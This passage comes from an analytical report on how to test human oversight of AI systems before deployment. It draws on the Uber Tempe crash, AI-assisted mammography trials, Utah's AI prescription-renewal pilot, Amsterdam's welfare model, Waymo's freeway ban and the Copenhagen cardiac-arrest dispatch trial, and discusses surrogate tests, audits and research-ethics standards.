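| 4 | 3 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 8% |

The average error rate is 9% under the new arrangement and 11% under the old one, so a change with no effect appears to prevent errors. This happens because most of the new arrangement's data comes from later periods. Comparing offices within the same period corrects this. In period 3, for example, both groups have an error rate of 10%.

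With only four offices, the order may still skew the results by chance. There are 24 possible orders, so even the most favourable one would come up by chance about 4% of the time. Effects that build slowly are also hard to measure, because by the time the first office has fully adapted, few offices are left for comparison. The design ends with every office using the new arrangement, so the agency needs a rule for stopping the rollout if early results are bad.

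### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Parliament Magazine describes her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

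The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a set test route. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
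| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them.

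Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the system would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

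The design therefore relied on the operator. She was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had good reason to doubt that its operators would be attentive. It had trained them for three weeks, including exercises with motorised dummies on a closed course, but people in an exercise expect something to happen. On the job, this operator had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB points out that overseers tend to miss rare failures. Uber also filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. In less than a year, its occasional checks had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked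 this operator's recordings before the crash.

About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one so that it could run more test cars. A new tablet had made it easier to log events, which had been the second person's job. But the second person had also watched the road and discouraged the driver from using a phone, so the change removed a check.

The long record of earlier trips was weak evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of the company's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode involved hitting a pedestrian. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian rule out only rates above about one such crash per 17,000 trips. Some of those trips also presumably had two people in the car, so they tested a different arrangement.

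The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept its cars to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 mph, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car had two people in it and a camera system that alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

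The Parliament Magazine's article argues that the EU should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk AI. Even without such a trial, Uber could have used its recordings to measure how often operators looked away. It could also have compared operators working alone with those working in pairs before changing the number of operators in every car.

### An extra reader for mammograms

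A Hungarian breast-screening provider staged its rollout without removing any human check. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how the provider used Mia for the same kind of extra review as in GEMINI. A senior radiologist looked again when the AI flagged a woman whom the usual double reading had not recalled.

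| | First pilot | Extended pilot | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mammograms | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Extra reviews | 396 | 1,024 | 1,186 |
| Extra recalls | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Extra cancers found | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The extended pilot includes the first pilot's cases, so the total is 24 extra cancers, not 30.

The AI found additional cancers at every stage, but the number fell from 1.4 to 0.7 per 1,000, which could be chance. The extra recalls also became less accurate. Cancer was found in 13 of 22 women during the extended pilot and 11 of 48 in daily use, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Before daily use began, the provider had raised the AI's threshold so that staff could keep up with the reviews. It had also reduced the number of senior radiologists reviewing each flagged case from three to one. Because the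 provider made both changes together, it can't tell how much each contributed.

Several of the researchers worked for Mia's maker, which had an interest in a good result. Still, the rollout limited the possible harm. The AI could not cancel a recall, so the main risk to a woman was an unnecessary recall, which 37 women had during the seven months of daily use. For the next stage, the data suggested a stricter threshold, which would have cut the reviews in daily use from 1,186 to 457 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers.

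### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's programme withdraws human checking in stages. Since early 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process requests to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. A doctor reviews every renewal at first, and the company later checks only a sample.

Accounts of the stages differ. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they do. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then of a random sample of about 10%.

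On either account, the numbers are small for a system meant to run without a doctor's approval. If none of 250 patients came to harm, the state could exclude only harm rates above 1.2%, and that limit would apply to the AI with a doctor reviewing its decisions. A count also measures only how much review has taken place, so the gate needs a condition on the results too.

Doctors' disagreements with the AI are more informative. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate.

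The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed a case only after the first disagreed, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Second doctors might have objected to some of the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Some doctors may have agreed out of automation bias, which deliberately planted errors could reveal.

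The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes intermittent rather than continuous. Arithmetic supports that concern, because if 1 renewal in 1,000 is harmful and doctors check a random 10%, they will see one harmful renewal in every 10,000 on average, by which time about ten patients will have received one.

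The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to send monthly reports, which can alert the state to problems, and lets either side end the 12-month arrangement at any time. But Doctronic must report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, and a patient who falls ill may never tell the company.

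After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a doctor still approved every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases. After seven months, the pilot was still in the first phase.

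### Why Amsterdam stopped

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can send suspicious ones for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened when the city built a model called Smart Check to make that choice instead.

The first version, tested in 2022, wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as those with Western ones. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The model's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register therefore listed fairer treatment and better selection among its expected advantages.

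In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The city tested whether the model was unbiased and whether it chose cases better than people did, and the model failed both tests. It flagged more applicants than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who needed investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

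The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but the city official responsible for social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. The official later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify.

The pilot exposed a failure that the earlier tests had missed, but it was too small to reliably confirm fairness. Suppose the 1,600 applicants formed two equal groups, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of one and 7% of the other. The margin of error on that two-point gap would be about 2.3 points, so the city could not tell whether the gap was real. If the only requirement for expanding a rollout is that the pilot found no significant bias, a smaller pilot is more likely to pass. The city could instead have required enough applications to rule out any gap larger than it was willing to accept.

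### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo's taxis have no safety driver, so the company introduces them gradually, by place and type of road. It starts with closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By November 2026, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

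On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway driving in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

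The regulator acted on near misses, which are more common than injuries and so give earlier warning. A car that drives into a work zone may hit nobody, but if cars keep doing it, someone will probably get hurt. Waiting for enough injuries to estimate a rate would have meant letting road workers be injured first.

The freeway restriction also reversed only one part of the rollout. Waymo could continue on city streets, where the evidence was different, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may hesitate longer before acting. However, two halts in one year suggest that whatever Waymo changed after the first was not enough to justify returning to freeways.

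### Who goes first, and who can stop

The people in the first stage of a rollout often have little choice about being there. Uber had offered free rides in its test cars but stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development. After that, the members of the public still exposed to its tests were people crossing the road, who had not chosen to take part. (A later section covers what the law requires before live tests of this kind.) Doctronic's patients must at least acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI before they use it. Amsterdam's applicants needed the money, and a year before the pilot began, the city's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the experiment.

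An agency can start with simple cases or with volunteers, which is kinder but makes the results less likely to hold for everyone else. If it has no good reason to put one office before another, it can choose the order at random, which at least keeps it from picking the poorest neighbourhood to get the untested version first.

Early stages should also favour decisions that staff can undo. An agency can pay a wrongly refused claimant a week later, though by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment. In Utah, once doctors review renewals only after they are issued, they can cancel the rest of a prescription, but the patient may already have taken some of the pills. Starting with 30-day renewals before moving to 90-day ones would limit how long a mistake lasts. Even in Hungary, some of the women recalled during the pilots had already been told that their mammograms were clear.

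The pressure to continue grows with each stage. Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm, and the people who had worked on it for years believed they could fix it. Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, which probably doesn't cover much of a doctor's time, so the company has a financial reason to reach the later phases. Conditions written in advance help only if someone is willing to enforce them, preferably someone whose job or income doesn't depend on the result.

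Stopping a rollout has drawbacks too. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check because the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals in the pilot. Applicants went back to being assessed by caseworkers, who had shown the same bias in the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

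## How well the substitutes predict field results

Checking a substitute means comparing its forecast with the results of a field experiment on the same arrangement. Few arrangements have had both a forecast and a field experiment. One of them is an AI system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen.

### Cardiac arrests in Copenhagen

When someone in Copenhagen calls the emergency number, the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, has to work out from the caller's words whether the patient's heart has stopped. If it has, the dispatcher sends an ambulance and a doctor and talks the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a machine-learning model that follows the call and, every second, updates its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest. If the probability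 passes a threshold, an alert can appear on the dispatcher's screen.

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, researchers had already replayed 108,607 old calls through the same model. The model then ran on 169,049 live calls from September 2018 to December 2019.

| | Replay of old calls | Live calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests flagged (sensitivity) | 84.1% | 85.0% |
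| Other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 97.3% | 97.4% |

The replay predicted the model's accuracy almost perfectly. The model flagged 85.0% of the live arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%, so it seemed able to help them.

In the trial, a computer program randomly showed each alert to the dispatcher or hid it. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%), and those who didn't recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). (Both figures are above 77.5% because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and these were probably easier for people to recognise too.) The difference could be chance (P = .15), with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better. Both groups took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest.

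Blomberg and colleagues had expected a larger gain. They based the trial's size on the earlier study, in which the model recognised 10 percentage points more arrests than the dispatchers did. That gap compares the AI alone with dispatchers alone. It equals the benefit of giving dispatchers the alerts only if they act on every correct alert and still catch the arrests that the model misses. Dispatchers without the alert missed 9.5% of the flagged arrests, so acting on every alert would have gained 9.5 points. The actual gain was 2.6 points, about a quarter of that. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small would need about 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group, or roughly seven years of calls at this trial's pace.

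The replay was right about the model because the model received the same input both times, a caller and a dispatcher talking. It was a poor guide to the arrangement because no dispatcher in the old recordings had ever seen an alert. (It also couldn't reveal that the server was too small for the job. The model missed a quarter of all calls during the trial because of downtime.)

### What the false alarms contributed

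The replay did contain a warning about how dispatchers might respond, because its results implied that most alerts would be false. About 660 in every 100,000 live calls concerned a cardiac arrest. With the accuracy measured in the replay, the model would flag 555 of those and also 2.7% of the other 99,340 calls, which is 2,682 false alerts. Only about 17% of its alerts would be right, close to the 17.8% found in the live calls.

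A dispatcher who has seen more than four false alerts for every real one has good reason to trust the caller's answers over the screen. Blomberg and colleagues recommend reducing false alerts and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. But the trial can't show that false alerts caused the hesitation, because every dispatcher faced the same mix. Timing may also have mattered. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so many were probably about to recognise it anyway.

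The trial's main result also leaves out false alerts. The researchers randomised 5,242 flagged calls and then excluded 4,588 of them, mostly because no cardiac arrest had occurred. The result therefore shows how often dispatchers recognised real arrests, but not how often a false alert led them to send an emergency crew to someone whose heart was beating. A smaller concern is that excluding cases after randomisation can unbalance the groups if the alert affects which cases remain. There is little sign of that here, since 12.3% of calls remained in one group and 12.6% in the other.

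Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on whether a city has enough ambulances to make those 28 trips without delaying help for someone else.

Hiding alerts from the control group probably led dispatchers to miss about nine more arrests. They missed 32 arrests that the model had flagged, but at the other group's miss rate, they would have missed about 23 of those even with the alert on screen.

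### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial had better results than the simulations had suggested. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

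The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports this as a 12% reduction, but the counts were 82 and 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

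Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity can make a screening programme look better than it is, because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including ones that would have stayed hidden for years. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after those two years, or never.

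The closest simulation of this design was a Norwegian study by Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. They ran 122,969 past examinations through Transpara, an AI system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One of their 11 scenarios assigned one reader to examinations scored 1 to 7 and two readers to the rest. MASAI also used Transpara, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the recall rates from the trial's interim analysis.

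| | Norwegian simulation | MASAI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read once | 70% | about 89% |
| Change in reading | −35% | −44% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.1 → 6.1 (at most 6.4) | 5.0 → 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.7 → 1.3 at best | 1.76 → 1.55 |
| Women recalled | 3.2% → 2.9% | 2.0% → 2.2% (interim) |

The difference in reading comes almost entirely from the cut-off. If 70% of examinations lose one of their two readings, total reading falls by 35%, and if 89% do, it falls by 44%. Researchers can calculate this from a replay. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a second simulation of the same rule, in which the workload fell by 32.6% and the rule missed none of the cancers that double reading had found.

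But neither simulation predicted that screening would find 29% more cancers. The Norwegian one reused the readers' original assessments and removed some of the second readings, so the number of cancers detected could only stay the same or fall. Moving the cut-off closer to MASAI's would have slightly lowered that number, because more of the cancers would have had only one reading.

Larsen and colleagues saw this limitation and calculated an upper bound. Among the women whose mammograms had reached a meeting of radiologists, 45 later had an interval cancer. Catching all 45 would have raised detection by 5%. That bound leaves out cancers found at the next screening round. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 41.9% of women with a screen-detected cancer and an earlier mammogram on file had received the AI's top score at the earlier round. Radiologists who see the AI's marks may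 find some of these cancers two years sooner, which probably explains part of MASAI's gain.

The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the sorting, because every woman in the AI group had both. The comparison is also between two countries. The Norwegian women were aged 50 to 69, and their programme recalled more of them to begin with. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a service with newer staff might not match its results.

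A matching number from a different arrangement would be even weaker evidence. De Vries and colleagues modelled a workflow in Scotland that reduced reading by 44%, the same as in MASAI, but it used a different product and a different rule for dropping the second reader. The British and Hungarian simulation by Sharma and colleagues, in which the AI replaced the second reader, wasn't a forecast of MASAI either.

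Dispatchers in Copenhagen gained less from the AI than its accuracy suggested, while radiologists in Sweden gained more than the replay of their Norwegian colleagues suggested. An agency therefore can't correct a replay by subtracting a fixed amount from the estimated benefit. The same is true of radiologists' laboratory scores.

### Records compared with randomised trials

Two comparisons are too few to establish a track record. Medicine has a much longer one for estimates made from existing records. In a *target trial emulation*, researchers describe the trial they want to run, find patients in health records who would have qualified, and compare those who received each treatment, adjusting for differences between the groups. If someone has run the real trial, researchers can check their estimate against its result.

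Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 such pairs.

| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Results differ by no more than chance would explain | 79% | 87% |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

A close emulation has a similar comparison treatment and a well-recorded outcome, and avoids features that records capture badly, such as delayed treatment effects. Trials of cancer treatments have been harder to emulate. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, only 9 of 21 emulations matched the trial on both the size of the effect and its statistical significance.

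On average, the 106 emulations gave estimates only about 3% below those of the trials. The average difference was this small because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled, so an agency that makes a single estimate could be further off.

The emulation researchers also had an advantage that an agency wouldn't have, because in every pair the trial's results were public before the emulation began. Only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration, so some researchers may have adjusted their methods until their answer matched the trial's, or left a bad match unpublished. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those observational studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. They were less carefully designed than modern emulations, so hindsight may not explain all of the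 difference, but an agency forecasting an untried arrangement would, like those earlier researchers, have no trial results to guide it.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to oversight. Drugs were the subject of 99 of the 106 pairs. Wang and colleagues left out behavioural, educational and policy interventions because these depend on context and are hard to standardise. Oversight arrangements have more in common with those interventions than with drugs, so a correlation of 0.83 is probably optimistic for an agency that wants to use its files to estimate the effect of a second reviewer.

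### Offline estimates compared with live tests

Online companies run so many experiments that they can check their estimates far more often. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and Moakler (2022) tried to recover the result of each of 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook without using the randomisation. Even with more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more than a court or benefits office has about anyone, they couldn't reliably estimate what an advertising campaign had achieved. Their two methods also disagreed with each other, giving median estimated effects of 83% and 173% for one group of outcomes.

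Facebook's software chooses who sees an advertisement through a complicated process that keeps changing, and the researchers had to adjust for that selection statistically. A benefits agency has the same problem when officials choose cases for review without recording why.

Estimates can go wrong even when a company chose at random and recorded the probabilities. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) compared several forms of off-policy evaluation with 39 live tests of a product recommendation system. The old system had rarely shown some of the products that the new one favoured, so a few records had very large weights. Analysts often cap such weights to keep the estimate stable.

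| | Simple capped estimator | Best estimator tested |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the live result | −0.15 | 0.49 |
| Real improvements that it failed to identify | 64% | 16% |
| Predicted improvements that proved real | 28% | 56% |

Capping made new systems look worse than they were, because it discarded part of the credit for successful recommendations that the old system seldom made. The best estimator corrected for this within each user's situation, but 44% of the improvements it predicted still didn't occur. It may be accurate enough for choosing which ideas to test live, which is how the company planned to use it, but it would be a poor basis for changing how a court handles bail without testing the change first.

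Some companies report better results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a strong correlation between simulated conversations and live outcomes at the bank Nubank. In the bank's card-delivery service, customers rated the new AI agent 37 points higher than earlier versions. Even an imprecise test can predict the direction of a change that large, so the correlation may be weaker evidence that simulations can predict small improvements.

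GitHub's experience with Copilot, which suggests code for programmers to accept or dismiss, shows how much can depend on the way suggestions are presented. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that a new model raised accuracy on one offline test from 75.9% to 82.3%. When GitHub deployed the model without other changes, programmers dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of suggested text still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%. The offline test compared the new model with one old model, while the live test compared it with two old models working together, so this isn't a clean case of a failed forecast.

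A later experiment is easier to interpret because GitHub kept the new model the same and only stopped showing programmers certain suggestions that they had already ignored. Dismissals fell by 22%, with no significant change in the number of suggestions accepted. An offline test of the model could not have predicted this, because the model was identical in both groups. A hospital might likewise alter how often staff dismiss alerts by changing only when the alerts appear.

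### A test can be right about cases and wrong about changes

Organisations usually validate a test by asking whether it agrees with experts case by case. But an agency that is deciding whether to adopt a change needs to know something else. Suppose a benefits agency measures officials' catch rate in a laboratory test with seeded errors, and experts confirm that the test scores every decision correctly. The agency tries three changes, with these invented results:

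| Change | Effect on catch rate in the test | Effect on catch rate at work |
|---|---|---|
| A warning banner on doubtful files | +10 points | 0 |
| A written explanation of the AI's output | +8 points | −3 points |
| Five more minutes per file | +5 points | +5 points |

Officials might read the banner in a two-hour test but stop noticing it after a month. The explanation might help people who study it carefully but only reassure people in a hurry. The test's results for individual decisions were correct, but its ranking put the only useful change last.

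In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from the music-streaming company Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) calls the missing property *trial-level surrogacy*. A test has this property if, across many changes of the same kind, the effect measured in the test predicts the effect in the field. The term comes from medicine, where a blood marker may predict which patients live longer without predicting which drugs prolong life. Schultzberg proves that agreement on individual cases is neither sufficient nor necessary for this property.

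To measure how well a substitute test predicts field results, an organisation needs past changes that it has evaluated with both the substitute test and a field experiment. It then calculates the squared correlation between the two sets of effects, which is the share of the variation in field effects that a straight-line fit to the test results explains. The value ranges from 0 for no prediction to 1 for perfect prediction.

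### How noise hides a good test

Errors of measurement make this figure look too low, because a small field experiment may miss the true effect by a wide margin even if the substitute predicted it exactly. The *reliability* of a set of measurements is the share of their variation that is real:

reliability = variance of the true effects ÷ (variance of the true effects + variance of the noise)

In Schultzberg's worked example, the true effects in the test have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. In the field experiments, the true effects and the noise each have a variance of 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the organisation will on average observe about

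0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

An agency that saw 0.24 might discard a useful test. The best estimator for product recommendations had a correlation of 0.49 with the live results, which is also 0.24 when squared, so it too may be more useful than that figure suggests.

Organisations usually know roughly how noisy their measurements are, so they can subtract the noise from the variances and recover the true relationship. The correction assumes that errors in the test and in the field are unrelated. If the agency uses some of the same cases for both, an unusual batch will push both results in the same direction. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true value of 0.6 look like 0.86. An agency should therefore use different cases in its laboratory test and its field experiment.

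Mixing different kinds of change can also make a test look more predictive than it is. Suppose new AI models tend to raise both test scores and field results by a lot, while changes to the wording of a form do little to either. A chart of all the changes would slope upwards, even if test scores didn't predict which models or which wordings did better in the field. Schultzberg constructs an example in which the squared correlation is 0 within each of two groups but 0.81 across both combined.

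In a demonstration on real data, Schultzberg used headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the field outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the squared correlation was only 0.023 after correction for noise. The reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74, so noise wasn't the main problem. The correlation was probably low because clarity and clicks are different things, and a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. The result shows that measuring the wrong thing precisely doesn't help, though not that substitute tests are generally useless. Any agency runs this risk if it tests whether officials like an explanation when it wants to know whether they catch more errors.

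### Why some changes still need a trial

Once an organisation has established that its test predicts field results reasonably well, it could adopt changes that do very well in the test, reject those that do very badly, and run field experiments on the rest. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true squared correlation is 0.6 and the chance that an adopted change doesn't help is limited to 10%. The organisation could then adopt 14% of changes and reject 6% on the test alone. The other 80% would still need a field experiment, even though the test is a good substitute.

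The rule also stops the organisation from learning how the best-scoring changes work in the field, because it adopts them without a trial. Suppose an agency's suppliers learn what its laboratory test contains and tune their software to do well on it. Their products will get high scores and go into use without a field experiment. The agency will still run experiments on products with middling scores, but for those products the laboratory test may predict field results as well as it ever did. This resembles the selective-labels problem in bail decisions.

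The remedy is to test a random sample of the high-scoring changes in a field experiment anyway, which Schultzberg calls an *audit*. The sample has to be random because managers might otherwise pick the changes they are already worried about or sure of, and neither group represents the rest.

Schultzberg simulated an organisation whose test stops working for the highest scores. Without audits, 31% of the changes it adopted brought no benefit or did harm, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the ordinary field experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the organisation audited 40% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted untested, it noticed the problem in 96% of runs.

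An audit requires less of an organisation than an ordinary trial does in one respect. The organisation was about to adopt the change for everyone, so it only has to keep some cases on the old arrangement for a while for comparison.

### What carries over from online products

The reasoning about changes, noise and audits applies to any organisation, but the numbers vary with what the organisation does. Spotify or Upworthy can run hundreds of experiments and count clicks within minutes. A screening service may wait two years for interval cancers, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

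Few public bodies have enough past trials to estimate trial-level surrogacy. If an agency had ten changes with perfectly measured results and found a squared correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.89, so the test could be nearly worthless or excellent. In the simulation with audits, detecting the fault typically took about 27 audited changes, so an agency that audited two changes a year would need more than 13 years.

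The limit on harmful changes would also have to be stricter. A streaming service can tolerate a 10% chance that a new feature annoys people, because it can remove the feature the next week. The same chance of increasing wrongful detentions is much harder to accept. With a stricter limit, even fewer changes could skip a trial.

If hospitals that run a field experiment on an AI system also published what their replays and reader studies had predicted beforehand, other agencies could learn which substitutes to trust for that kind of system. The predictions would need to be specific. "Dispatchers will recognise 10 points more arrests" is useful because Copenhagen could find out that it was wrong. Until such predictions and results are collected, an agency has to judge a substitute mainly by which parts of the arrangement it leaves out. In the table, long-run adaptation means changes in overseers'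 habits, skills and trust over months or years.

| Method | The AI | The overseer's response | Outcome for affected people | Long-run adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, on past cases | No | Only what followed the old decisions | No |
| Recorded or invented cases | Only on the chosen cases | Yes, under test conditions | No | No |
| Shadow mode, AI alone | Yes, on live cases | No | Only what follows the usual decisions | No |
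| Shadow mode with a second team | Yes, on live cases | Partly, since nothing depends on it | Only what follows the usual decisions | Slightly, if the team works for months |
| Estimation from records | Yes, if the records include its use | Yes, at the old workload | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Only if the records cover long use |
| Staged rollout | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to attribute without a comparison group | Partly, if the stages are long |
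| Field experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for rare harms | Only if the trial is long |

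## Consent, third-party risk and the law

In a field experiment, some affected people may get a worse decision than they otherwise would have. Research ethics has standards for when that is acceptable, but they developed mainly around patients who enrol in medical studies, and defendants or benefit claimants often haven't enrolled in the experiment that affects them.

### Consent, minimal risk and equipoise

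*Informed consent* means that people freely agree to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what could go wrong, and can later withdraw. Ethics boards can waive consent if the research has important social value, poses minimal risk and could not feasibly be done without the waiver (see the section on shadow mode).

American federal rules define minimal risk as risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. A night in jail is well above that. But defendants in Dane County faced a bail hearing with or without the trial, which added only the chance that the judge would see a printout. If a board counts only the added risk, many oversight trials look harmless. However, the added risk is often what the trial is supposed to measure, so a board that waives consent on this ground does so before anyone knows how large that risk is. Replays and laboratory tests can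 at least give the board a rough estimate.

*Equipoise* is real uncertainty about which option is better. Without it, researchers would knowingly give some people the worse option. Few researchers are personally undecided, since people usually expect the systems they build to be useful. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman therefore proposed in 1987 that honest disagreement among experts is enough, even if individual researchers have a preference.

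Before the Copenhagen trial, Blomberg and colleagues had little doubt left about their model's accuracy, but there was good reason to be unsure how much its alerts would help dispatchers. Similarly, a benefits agency whose AI outperforms its officials in a replay may still be in equipoise about whether officials do better with the AI's help.

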